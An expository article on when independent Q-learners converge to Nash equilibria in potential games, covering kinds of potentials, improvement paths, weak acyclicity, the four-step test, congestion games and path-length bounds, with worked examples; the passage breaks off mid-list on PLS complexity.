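# Independent Q-learning in potential games: when it converges to a Nash equilibrium

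## Potential games and learners that see only their own payoffs

A potential game has a single function of all players' actions that rises or falls by exactly what a player gains or loses when that player alone switches actions. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the class in 1996. In independent Q-learning, a player learns a game by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of the payoff from each of its actions and updates the estimate for an action each time it receives a payoff from it, ignoring the other players.

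Some engineered systems are potential games in which each player sees only its own payoffs. *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes potential games as a design template for systems with no central controller, such as wireless devices that must share channels. The designer chooses a target for the whole system and gives each device a payoff that rises only when the target does. If the payoffs are exactly aligned with the target, the target is the potential, and the outcomes where no device can raise its payoff by changing only its own action are local optima of the target. Game theorists usually assume that players know their payoffs from the start. On a newly built network, the delays are unknown until traffic flows, so the devices have to learn their payoffs while they play.

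### Profiles, best replies and equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions. A profile a assigns one action to each player, and player i's payoff at a is uᵢ(a). The payoff uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) is what player i gets by switching to action b while the other players keep their actions from a.

The smallest useful example is a matching game. Two players, Row and Column, each pick A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

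| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the matching game, Row's best reply to A is A, and its best reply to B is B. A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player is playing a best reply, so no player can gain by changing its own action alone. The matching game has two, (A, A) and (B, B).

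Players may also randomise, using a mixed strategy that gives each action a probability. A set of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose Column plays A with probability q. Then Row's expected payoff is q from A and 1 − q from B, so Row is indifferent only at q = 1/2. The same holds for Column, so the game has a third equilibrium, in which both play A with probability 1/2 and match half the time. This equilibrium is unstable, because if q rises even to 0.51, Row's only best reply is to play A every time.

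An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating. Both pure equilibria of the matching game are strict, but the coin-flipping equilibrium is not. A game is generic if no player has payoff ties between their own actions, and Chapman and colleagues point out that every pure equilibrium of a generic game is strict. A strict equilibrium gives learners a margin for error. Their estimates still rank the best action first if each is off by less than half the payoff gap between the best and second-best actions.

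### The potential

An exact potential is a function P of the profile such that, for every profile a, every player i and every action b open to that player,

uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) = P(b, a₋ᵢ) − P(a).

Take a profile a\* at which P is largest. Then for every player i and every action b,

uᵢ(b, a\*₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a\*) = P(b, a\*₋ᵢ) − P(a\*) ≤ 0,

so nobody gains by deviating and a\* is a pure Nash equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many profiles, one of which must maximise P, and so every finite potential game has at least one pure equilibrium. The argument needs only that no single switch raises P. A profile can meet that condition without being the overall maximum, and it is then an equilibrium too, possibly a poor one.

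In the matching game the common payoff serves as the potential, but a game can have a potential even when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose Column also collects a bonus of 5 whenever Row plays B. Column's own choice doesn't affect the bonus, so its gains from switching are unchanged and P is still a potential. P is still 1 at both (A, A) and (B, B), although Column now earns 1 at (A, A) and 6 at (B, B). A potential therefore measures players' incentives to switch actions, and may be a very poor measure of how well off they are.

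An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which, at each step, one player switches to an action that gives it a strictly higher payoff. From the mismatch (A, B), Row can switch to B or Column can switch to A, and either move ends the path at an equilibrium. In a finite potential game, every improvement path ends because the potential rises at each step, and it can end only at a profile where no player can improve by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need a coordinator or knowledge of P, but they do need to know which switches would raise their own payoffs.

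### Estimating what an action pays

A player that does not know the payoffs can estimate them. Q-learning in its full form handles problems whose state changes over time, and it adds to each payoff an estimate of what the next state is worth. When the same game simply repeats and the players do not look ahead, that term drops out. What remains is an averaging rule. After playing action a and receiving a payoff, the learner sets

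Q(a) := Q(a) + step × (payoff − Q(a))

and leaves its estimates for all other actions alone. The bracket is the error of the old estimate as judged by the latest payoff, and the step, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much of that error to correct.

With a step of 1/n on the nth trial of an action, the rule computes the mean of that action's payoffs. If Q is the mean of the first n − 1 payoffs, the new value is ((n − 1)Q + payoff)/n, which is the mean of all n. For example, payoffs of 1, 0 and 1 give estimates of 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The starting value does not matter because the first step is 1, so the first payoff replaces it.

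Suppose now that one player learns while all the others keep to fixed strategies, pure or mixed. Each trial of action a then draws a payoff from the same distribution, whose mean is the true value of a against those opponents. The estimate converges to that mean with probability one under three conditions:

- the learner tries every action infinitely often;
- the steps for each action sum to infinity;
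- the squares of those steps have a finite sum.

Endless trials are needed because an estimate can't improve without data. The steps must shrink slowly enough to remove the initial error but fast enough to damp the noise. Each update multiplies the old error by (1 − step) and adds step × noise. If the steps had a finite sum, part of the initial error would remain forever. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, exactly half of it remains. If the squared steps had an infinite sum, as with a constant step, new noise would keep moving the estimate. For example, if Row uses a constant step of 0.1 against a Column player who flips a coin, Row's estimate for A keeps fluctuating around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, give steps of 1/nʳ, with r above 1/2 and at most 1, as a family that meets both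 conditions.

A constant step size weights recent payoffs more heavily, so the estimate can follow a value that drifts, whereas a sample mean over ten thousand rounds barely responds to the next hundred. Against fixed opponents the value doesn't drift, so this weighting only makes the estimate noisier.

These results apply to learners that store a separate number for each action in a table. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning methods generally lack global convergence guarantees when a neural network or another approximation replaces the table.

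### Choosing an action

A learner needs a rule for choosing actions from its estimates. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it can get stuck on a worse action after one unlucky trial of a better one. Always picking at random avoids this, but then the learner never uses the values it learns. Two common rules compromise between these extremes.

An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly from all its actions, including that one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it plays the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time. It ignores the size of the gap between the estimates, so when two nearly equal estimates switch order, its behaviour changes abruptly.

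Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, gives action a the probability

exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions and τ > 0 is the temperature. With estimates of 1 and 0, the better action gets probability 0.73 at τ = 1, 0.88 at τ = 0.5 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. The probabilities change smoothly as the estimates change, which makes softmax learners easier to analyse. The temperature has meaning only relative to the payoffs: multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten.

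Either rule can keep its randomness constant or reduce it over time. With a fixed ε, the learner tries every action infinitely often but never stops making mistakes. If ε shrinks like 1/t in round t, it goes to zero, but the learner still tries every action infinitely often because the sum of 1/t diverges. If ε shrinks like 1/t², the sum converges, and the learner may stop trying an action while its estimate is still wrong. For a single learner facing fixed opponents, the choice rule affects whether the estimates converge only through whether every action is tried infinitely often.

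### Independent learners and joint-action learners

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of learner by what they observe, and the field still uses this distinction. An independent learner observes only its own action and payoff, and updates one estimate for each of its actions. A joint-action learner also observes the other players' actions, and updates one estimate for each action profile. In the matching game, an independent learner has two estimates and a joint-action learner has four. With ten players and three actions each, an independent learner has 3 estimates and a joint-action learner has 59,049.

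A joint-action learner cannot read its best action directly from its table, because the value of playing A depends on what the others will do. The version that Claus and Boutilier studied counts how often each other player has used each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and uses them to weight its profile values when averaging. It therefore keeps the rules of the game separate from the other players' habits, while an independent learner combines them in one estimate. If Column has played A 80% of the time, an independent Row ends up with an estimate near 0.8 for A, which becomes wrong if Column changes its habits. A joint-action learner's four profile values would still be right, and only its frequencies would be out of date.

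Chapman and colleagues make the same point in terms of noise. A joint-action learner has to average out random disturbances in the payoffs. To an independent learner, the other players' unobserved changes of action also look like noise, and the pattern of this noise changes as those players learn.

Independent learning suits a player that does not know others are present or cannot identify their actions. A player that could watch the others may also choose to ignore them. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) uses the term "local action learners" for this setting and describes the common approach of treating the game as a separate single-agent problem for each player.

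The first test in Claus and Boutilier used the matching game with payoffs of 10 in place of 1. If both independent learners explore uniformly at random, each correctly estimates that both its actions are worth 5, because the other player matches it half the time whatever it does. These estimates don't help the players coordinate. With softmax choice and a falling temperature, a player whose estimate for one action was higher by chance used that action more, which raised the value of the same action for the other player. Over 100 trials the pairs coordinated quickly, on each of the two equilibria about half the time, and the estimates for the actions they settled on tended to 10. Joint-action learners did only slightly better. They had more information, but the averages they fed into the softmax rule were close to the values the independent learners had learned directly.

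### Do independent learners follow an improvement path?

That experiment is encouraging, and the theory of potential games suggests a reason for its result. Every improvement path in these games is finite and ends at a pure equilibrium, so independent learners would reach one if they moved along such a path.

In an improvement path, however, players move one at a time, and each switch strictly raises the mover's payoff given the others' current actions. Independent learners all update at once. They judge their actions by averages of past payoffs, earned against opponents who have since changed, and they also try actions at random, without following an improvement path. The guarantee for a single learner assumed fixed opponents, and Arslan and Yüksel observe that there is no general reason to expect convergence when everyone learns. They allowed that it might occur in games where players'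 interests are aligned, and described the case of potential games with more than two players as unresolved at the time.

### Three meanings of "converges"

Published results attach the word to different events, and the differences decide what a user of the theorem gets.

The strongest convergence claim is that, with probability one, there is a round after which the players stay at the same pure equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel prove a statement of this kind for a modified form of Q-learning. In their result, each player's baseline policy settles, meaning the action it plays when it is not exploring, but random exploration continues. For example, if two epsilon-greedy players with two actions each and ε = 0.1 have settled in this sense, at least one of them will still stray from its baseline action in nearly 10% of rounds.

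The claim also concerns a single equilibrium, whereas *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022) proves that, for a class of games with changing states, policies converge almost surely to the set of Nash equilibria. That set includes mixed equilibria, so such a guarantee would not by itself rule out the coin-flipping equilibrium of the matching game.

A weaker claim is that the probability of equilibrium play tends to one. Any process that settles at an equilibrium has this property, but a process with this property need not settle. Suppose players leave equilibrium in round t with probability 1/t, independently of other rounds, and return in the next. The probability that they are at equilibrium in round t tends to one, yet they leave infinitely often, again because the sum of 1/t diverges. The weaker claim is enough for somebody who will inspect the system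 once, at a late date, but not for somebody who plans to switch off monitoring after a certain point.

The theorem in Claus and Boutilier is of the weaker type, although their text also says "almost surely". It assumes that the step sizes meet the two summation conditions, that every action is tried infinitely often and has a nonzero probability in every round, and that exploration dies out over time. They support the theorem with an intuitive argument that they call somewhat informal, and Chapman and colleagues do not count it as a proof of convergence to Nash equilibrium.

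Finally, the players' mixed strategies may approach a quantal response equilibrium, also called a Nash distribution, in which each player's strategy is the softmax reply to the others' strategies. *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (Leslie and Collins, 2005) proves that strategies converge almost surely to such an equilibrium under its variant of Q-learning in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players receive the same payoff, as in the matching game.

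How close a quantal response equilibrium is to a Nash equilibrium depends on the temperature. In the matching game at τ = 0.25, one quantal response equilibrium has both players choosing A with probability 0.98, so they match in about 96% of rounds. At τ = 1, the only quantal response equilibrium has each player choosing A with probability 0.5, so learners can converge as a theorem guarantees and still fail to match in half of rounds. Lowering the temperature brings play closer to a strict Nash equilibrium but never all the way, because softmax choice gives every action a positive probability, while a strict equilibrium has each player choose a single action with certainty. This is why Chapman and colleagues say that a constant temperature generically rules out convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

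## Checking that a game has the finite improvement property

A game has the finite improvement property if every improvement path ends after finitely many steps. Convergence proofs for learners in potential games rely on this property or a weaker version of it, so a designer using such a proof must first check that the game has the required property.

### Why a potential rules out endless improvement

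Every finite game with an exact potential P has the finite improvement property, because P rises at each step of an improvement path. The path therefore can't repeat a strategy profile, and since the game has finitely many profiles, the path must end at a pure Nash equilibrium.

The argument fails if a player has infinitely many actions. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) gives the example of a single player who picks any whole number x and receives x. The payoff is a potential, but the player can always do better, so the game has no equilibrium.

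The proof requires only that P rise whenever the player who moves gains, regardless of the size of the rise. A function with this property is called a generalised ordinal potential. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that a finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when it has a generalised ordinal potential.

*Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short construction for the converse. Suppose that every improvement path ends. Let L(a) be the number of steps in the longest improvement path that starts at a, and set P(a) = −L(a). L(a) is finite because no path can repeat a profile. If one did, the players could repeat the loop forever. Suppose a player gains by moving the game from a to b. Putting that move in front of the longest path from b gives a path from a with L(b) + 1 steps. So L(a) ≥ L(b) + 1, and therefore P(b)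 > P(a).

### Four kinds of potential

Potentials come in four kinds, which differ in how closely the change in P must match a player's gain when only that player switches actions. The exact potential is the strictest.

| Potential | Condition when player i switches alone |
|---|---|
| Exact | P changes by exactly i's gain |
| Weighted | i's gain is wᵢ times the change in P, for a fixed wᵢ > 0 |
| Ordinal | P rises if and only if i gains |
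| Generalised ordinal | P rises whenever i gains, and may do anything when i is indifferent |

Each condition implies the one below it, but none of the converses holds. Three small games between Row and Column provide counterexamples, with Row's payoff listed first.

| Profile (Row, Column) | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (B, A) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
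| (B, B) | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (A, B) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Game 1 is the matching game with Column's payoffs doubled. It has a weighted potential, equal to 1 when the players match and 0 otherwise, with weights 1 for Row and 2 for Column. It has no exact potential, because the movers' gains from (A, A) down the table and back to the top are −1, 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 2. With an exact potential, they would add up to 0, since the path ends where it started.

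In Game 2, both players always prefer B, so the number of players choosing B is an ordinal potential. Row gains 1 from switching to B if Column plays A, and 2 if Column plays B. Column always gains 1 from switching to B. Over the same cycle around the table, Column's gains sum to 0 and Row's sum to −1. No positive weights can make the weighted total zero, so the game has no weighted potential.

Game 3 has an improvement path from (A, A) through (B, A) and (B, B) to (A, B), where it stops because Column is indifferent between its two actions. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 along this path form a generalised ordinal potential. The game has no ordinal potential, because one would have to be equal at (A, A) and (A, B), since Column is indifferent between them, yet rise at each of the three steps along the path. The two kinds of potential differ only when there are ties. If no player is ever indifferent,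 every switch is a gain in one direction and a loss in the other, so a generalised ordinal potential is also ordinal.

With an exact or ordinal potential P, the pure equilibria are exactly the profiles where no switch by a single player raises P. With a generalised ordinal potential, there may also be pure equilibria where such a switch does raise P. In Voorneveld's example, every payoff is zero, so every profile is an equilibrium and any function of the profiles is a generalised ordinal potential, including one that a single player's switch can raise at every profile but one.

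### Games where some improvement paths cycle

A game without the finite improvement property may still be weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium, though other paths may cycle.

*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) illustrates this with a routing problem. Three network nodes send traffic to a destination, either directly or through a neighbour. Node 1 can send through node 3, node 3 through node 2, and node 2 through node 1. Each node prefers the route through both other nodes, then the direct link, then the route through its neighbour alone. If all three send directly, no node wants to change, because a node that switches alone gets its least favourite route.

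Suppose that nodes 1 and 2 send directly while node 3 sends through node 2. Node 1 can gain by sending through node 3. Node 3 then gains by sending directly, node 2 by sending through node 1, node 1 by sending directly, node 3 by sending through node 2, and node 2 by sending directly. These six moves return the network to its starting point, and each is a best reply. But if node 3 had moved first, by switching to sending directly, the network would have settled at once. The network has a similar chance to settle at every second step. If the two nodes that can gain by moving at such a point are equally likely to go first, the network completes a full cycle with probability only 1/8. It therefore settles eventually with probability one, even though the game has no potential of any kind.

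In some games, players can leave a cycle and reach a Nash equilibrium only if one of them chooses an action that is better than its current one but not the best available. Fabrikant and colleagues show this with a three-action game.

| | Column plays H | Column plays T | Column plays X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays H | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays T | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays X | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

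The four cells in the top left are a game of matching pennies, in which Row wants to match and Column wants to differ. If both players always choose best replies, they circle among these cells forever. But at (H, T), Row can also raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by playing X. Column's best reply is then X, which leads to the equilibrium (X, X). So the game is weakly acyclic under better replies but not under best replies.

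If the 1 in the bottom row becomes a 0, (X, X) is still a strict equilibrium, but no improvement path reaches it from the cycle, so the game is not weakly acyclic. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives another example, a game with one pure equilibrium that improvement paths from some profiles cannot reach. Having a pure equilibrium is therefore not enough to make a game suitable for learners that follow improvement paths.

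Every game with the finite improvement property is weakly acyclic under best replies, and every game that is weakly acyclic under best replies is also weakly acyclic under better replies. Milchtaich shows that weakly acyclic games also have a kind of potential, a function that rises along at least one improving move from every profile that is not an equilibrium. This function is minus the length of the shortest improvement path to an equilibrium, instead of the longest.

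A user of a convergence theorem needs to know which class of games it covers. Arslan and Yüksel assume weak acyclicity under strict best replies, meaning best replies that improve on the current choice. Chapman and colleagues analyse one learning process for games that are weakly acyclic under best replies and another for the larger class of games that are weakly acyclic under better replies. These results all cover finite games with an exact potential, but a proof for exact potential games does not necessarily extend to the larger classes.

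### The four-step test

Checking the definition of an exact potential requires a function P, which a designer may not have. Monderer and Shapley found an equivalent test that uses only the payoffs. In this test, two players change their actions in turn while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The first player switches to another action, then the second player does the same, then the first returns to its original action, and finally the second does. The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every such loop, the moving player's gains in payoff over the four steps add up to zero.

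If P exists, the sum must be zero, because each gain is a change in P and the loop ends where it began. For the other direction, we can construct P by setting it to zero at some starting profile and defining it at any other profile as the total of the movers' gains along a path of single switches that leads there. This works only if every path to a profile gives the same total. Swapping the order of two consecutive moves by different players replaces two sides of a four-step loop with the other two, and the total stays the same because the loop sums to zero. Repeating such swaps, and merging successive moves by the same player, can turn any path into any other with the same endpoints.

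Chapman and colleagues test their learning algorithms on a three-player game. Rowena chooses Up or Down, and Colin and Matt each choose Left or Right. Each profile below lists their actions in that order, so URL means Rowena plays Up, Colin Right and Matt Left.

| Profile | Payoffs (Rowena, Colin, Matt) | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| ULL | 5, 5, 5 | 4 |
| URL | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| ULR | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| URR | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
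| DLL | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| DRL | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| DLR | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| DRR | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

The eight profiles are the corners of a cube, and the four-step loops are its six faces.

| Held fixed | Loop | Gains of the movers |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Left | ULL → DLL → DRL → URL → ULL | −4, 0, 0, 4 |
| Matt Right | ULR → DLR → DRR → URR → ULR | 0, 1, −1, 0 |
| Colin Left | ULL → DLL → DLR → ULR → ULL | −4, 0, 0, 4 |
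| Colin Right | URL → DRL → DRR → URR → URL | 0, 1, −1, 0 |
| Rowena Up | ULL → URL → URR → ULR → ULL | −4, 0, 0, 4 |
| Rowena Down | DLL → DRL → DRR → DLR → DLL | 0, 1, −1, 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, so the game has an exact potential. We can find it by setting P = 0 at DLL. Rowena gains 4 by moving to ULL, so P is 4 there. From DLL, Colin gains nothing by moving to DRL, and Matt then gains 1 by moving to DRR, so P is 1 at DRR. P is 0 at the remaining profiles. Starting from a different profile or value would only add a constant to P.

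The payoffs can also be written in terms of the potential P. If Up counts as matching Left and Down as matching Right, each player receives P, plus 1 if the other two players match each other. At URR, P is 0 and only Colin and Matt match, so Rowena gets 1 and the others get 0. In any game with an exact potential, each player's payoff is likewise the potential, which is the same for all players, plus a term that depends only on the other players' actions.

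In a two-player game with ten actions each, the test covers 2,025 loops, but checking the 81 loops between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns is enough, because the sum round any larger loop is the total of the sums round the smaller loops inside it. The test requires exact equality, so payoffs estimated from noisy data will almost always fail it. If Rowena's payoff at ULL were 6 instead of 5, two of the six sums would be −1 and the game would no longer have an exact potential. The same players would still gain from the same moves, so the old P would remain an ordinal potential and every improvement path would still end. Failing the four-step test therefore does not show that a game lacks the finite improvement property.

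### Tests that use only the direction of gains

One can check for the finite improvement property by drawing an arrow from each profile to every profile that a single player would gain by moving to. The game has the property if and only if the arrows contain no cycle. The check for weak acyclicity starts at the pure equilibria and follows the arrows backwards. The game is weakly acyclic under better replies if this search reaches every profile, and under best replies if it still reaches every profile when it follows only the arrows that lead to best replies.

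An ordinal potential requires slightly more than the finite improvement property, because loops that include ties also matter. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, showed that a finite game has an ordinal potential exactly when it has no weak improvement cycle, meaning a loop of moves in which no mover loses and at least one gains. Game 3 above has no ordinal potential, since three of the moves in its loop are gains and the fourth is a tie. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, turn this condition into a procedure. They draw an arrow for every move that does not make the mover worse off, then group the profiles that can reach each other along arrows. The game has an ordinal potential exactly when every arrow inside a group is a tie.

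These searches take time proportional to the number of profiles and arrows. A game with ten players and three actions each is easy to check, but with thirty players it has about 200 trillion profiles. Large games are usually described by a formula or a network instead of a table of payoffs, but checking them can still be hard. Fabrikant and colleagues report that deciding weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete even for games with a compact description, and computer scientists expect that no efficient general method exists for problems this hard.

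Fabrikant and colleagues proved that a game is weakly acyclic under best replies if it has exactly one pure equilibrium and still has exactly one after any set of actions is removed, as long as each player keeps at least one action. The routing game meets this condition. With two players, it is enough that every such reduced game has at least one pure equilibrium, but with three or more players this weaker condition does not guarantee weak acyclicity.

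### Why ties matter

The test game has an exact potential, but it isn't generic. At URL, for example, Rowena receives 0 from either action. The six profiles with potential 0 form a cycle, URL → DRL → DLL → DLR → ULR → URR → URL, in which each step changes one player's action and leaves that player's payoff at 0. Each step is also a best reply, so players who switch between equally good best replies could cycle forever. This does not contradict the finite improvement property, which concerns only moves that raise the moving player's payoff.

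Even so, both pure equilibria of this game are strict. A player who deviates alone from ULL loses 4, and one who deviates alone from DRR loses 1. At every profile in the ring, one player can also gain strictly by moving to an equilibrium, which is ULL for three of the profiles and DRR for the other three. Players who move at random among their best replies will therefore eventually leave the ring and then stay at an equilibrium.

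Game 3 has no strict equilibrium. Its only pure equilibrium is (A, B), where Column is indifferent between A and B. If Column switches to A, Row gains by switching to B, Column then gains by switching to B, and Row gains by switching back to A. This returns the players to (A, B), where Column can switch to A again. An improvement path would stop at (A, B), but a process that allows moves between tied actions has no resting point in this game. Milchtaich notes that, in general, a profile is a resting point for such a process if and only if it is a strict equilibrium.

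Ties are a particular problem for learners because learners compare estimates. When two actions have the same true value, which estimate is higher depends on noise, and the order can keep changing no matter how accurate the estimates become. An inertia rule or a tolerance for small differences can limit how often learners switch between the actions.

A designer who controls the payoffs can remove the ties and keep an exact potential by adding a small number to every player's payoff at each profile. The number is the same for all players but differs from profile to profile. Adding the same numbers to the old potential gives an exact potential for the new game. With suitably chosen numbers, no player is indifferent any more, and if the numbers are small enough, every strict preference stays as it was. Adding an independent random number to each player's payoffs would also break the ties, but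 it would usually destroy the exact potential.

Chapman and colleagues define a generic game more broadly, as one whose Nash equilibria keep their number and location after a small change to any single payoff. They give the absence of ties as a sufficient condition for this.

### When the payoffs are unknown

None of these tests works if nobody knows the payoffs, which is when players need to learn. The designer must then show from the structure of the game that a potential exists whatever the payoffs are. If payoffs are noisy, the argument has to hold for their means, so noise with mean zero does not affect it.

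Congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973, are the classic case. Players choose from a set of shared resources, such as roads or radio channels, and an action may use several resources at once. Resource r causes a delay dᵣ(k) to each of its users when k players use it. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on its resources, and its payoff is minus that cost. Let nᵣ(a) be the number of players who use resource r at profile a. Rosenthal's potential is then

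P(a) = −Σᵣ [dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(nᵣ(a))].

Suppose a player leaves resource r, which had nᵣ users, and joins resource s, which had nₛ. The sum for r loses its last term, dᵣ(nᵣ), which was the player's delay there. The sum for s gains the term dₛ(nₛ + 1), which is the player's delay now. So P changes by exactly the player's gain. If the player changes several resources at once, the same reasoning applies to each.

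Suppose three devices share two channels. Channel X has a delay equal to its number of users, and channel Y has a delay of twice that number. If all three use X, each has a delay of 3 and P = −(1 + 2 + 3) = −6. A device that moves to Y cuts its delay from 3 to 2, and P rises by 1, to −(1 + 2) − 2 = −5. Now no device can reduce its delay by moving. A device on X would go from 2 to 4, and the device on Y from 2 to 3. The total delay fell by 3, from 9 to 6, while P rose by only 1, so P is not minus the total delay.

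The proof does not depend on the values of the delays, so it applies even to a network that nobody has measured. It does require that a resource's delay depend only on how many players use it and be the same for all of them. If a channel is slower for some devices than for others, Rosenthal's formula no longer applies. Fabrikant and colleagues, describing earlier work by Milchtaich, note that such games are still weakly acyclic in some important cases. Monderer and Shapley proved a converse to Rosenthal's result, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game.

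A designer who sets the payoffs can also build in an exact potential, by making the players a team and paying each of them the value G(a) of a goal for the whole system. Another choice is to pay each player its own contribution,

uᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(0ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where 0ᵢ means that player i does nothing. The subtracted term does not depend on i's action, so i's gain from any switch is still the change in G. If the designer can ensure only that a player's payoff never rises without a rise in G, then G is still a generalised ordinal potential. Every improvement path ends, but G may miss some of the equilibria.

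Suppose the players in a finite game move in turn, see every earlier move, and choose complete plans for how to act at each of their turns. Milchtaich shows that such a game is weakly acyclic under best replies, whatever the payoffs. It may still have improvement cycles, because a player can change the part of its plan that covers situations that do not arise. That change does not lower the player's payoff at the time, but it can give another player a reason to change its own plan later.

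If a game is known but has no potential, a designer who controls the payoffs can replace them. Lakheshar and Rezagholi give all players the same new payoff, which is constant within each of the groups described above and rises along every improving move between groups. Strict equilibria of the original game remain equilibria, but new ones can appear. If a cycle of improvements runs through every profile, as in matching pennies, all the new payoffs are equal, so the players are indifferent between outcomes.

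The method was tested on 1,000 random two-player games with ten actions each, using an equation that approximates Q-learning in continuous time. Within the time limit, 96.6% of the converted games converged. Only 8.6% of the original games did, but each was given no more time than its converted version had needed. Average payoffs, measured in the original game on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.76 with the conversion and 0.79 without it. The method needs the full payoff table, so it can help a designer who knows the game but not players who have yet to discover their payoffs.

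## How many improvement steps lead to an equilibrium

The finite improvement property guarantees that every improvement path ends, but a path may take five steps or a billion.

### Two elementary bounds

An improvement path in a potential game never repeats a profile, so it has at most M − 1 steps in a game with M profiles. This bound soon becomes useless as players are added, because M grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, and thirty have about a billion.

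A second bound uses the size of the gains. Let δ be the smallest gain that any player can make by an improving switch. With an exact potential, each step raises P by at least δ, and P cannot exceed its maximum, so

number of steps ≤ (max P − min P) / δ.

For a known starting profile, its own potential can replace min P.

Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's cost is the number of drivers on the same road. This is a congestion game, so Rosenthal's potential applies. For games with costs, Φ = −P is easier to follow, and it falls as players improve. All ten drivers start on the first road, so Φ = 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55.

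| Drivers on each road | Φ | Gain of the next driver to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 55 | 9 |
| 9 and 1 | 46 | 7 |
| 8 and 2 | 39 | 5 |
| 7 and 3 | 34 | 3 |
| 6 and 4 | 31 | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 30 | none |

Φ falls from 55 to its minimum of 30, and the smallest gain is 1, so the bound is 25 steps. The drivers need only 5 because the early switches gain much more than 1. The order in which the drivers move makes no difference here, since only a driver on the busier road can gain by switching.

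### Longest paths and shortest paths

In other games the order matters a great deal. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and all receive the same payoff.

| Profile | AAA | AAB | ABB | ABA | BBA | BBB | BAB | BAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Neighbouring profiles in the table differ in one player's action, so players who start at AAA can move through all eight profiles in seven improving steps. Both elementary bounds equal 7 here, so neither can be improved in general. But if the first player moves first, the players reach BAA, the only equilibrium, in one step.

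Computer scientists call such an ordering a Gray code, and one exists for any number of two-action players. With n players, the longest improvement path has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. There is also a short path from every profile. The first player switches to B if not already there, and then the other players on B return to A, from left to right. Each move raises the payoff, and nobody moves more than once. With ten players, the longest path has 1,023 steps, but every profile has a path of at most 10 steps.

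Proofs about learners use the smaller of these two quantities. Arslan and Yüksel find the shortest path of strict best replies from each profile to an equilibrium, and define L as the length of the longest of these shortest paths. L is 10 in the ten-player game above and 5 in the road game, where it equals the length of the longest path.

L is also defined in weakly acyclic games where some improvement paths cycle, so there is no longest path. A shortest path never repeats a profile, so L is smaller than the number of profiles. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) bounds the learners' waiting time, and L is an exponent in that bound, so a modest increase in L can raise the bound greatly.

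The value of L depends on which moves a proof allows. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) uses a variant in which several players may switch in the same step, as long as each switch is a strict best reply to the current profile. In the road game, five of the ten drivers can then leave the crowded road together and reach equilibrium in one step, so L is 1 in this variant.

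Choosing the best available action at each step does not guarantee the quickest route to an equilibrium either. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025), which treats the grouping of network nodes into communities as a game, gives cases where merely better replies reach an equilibrium sooner than best replies, cases where they reach it later, and cases where both take equally long.

### Congestion games with exponentially long paths

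In the Gray code game, a short path to an equilibrium always exists, though the players may not follow it. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that some congestion games have starting profiles from which no short path exists. The paper studies how hard it is to compute an equilibrium by any method.

Their result concerns a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. In a PLS problem, the goal is a solution that no small change can improve. Three tasks must be quick, meaning that their running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description:

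- producing some solution to start from;
- computing the value of a solution;
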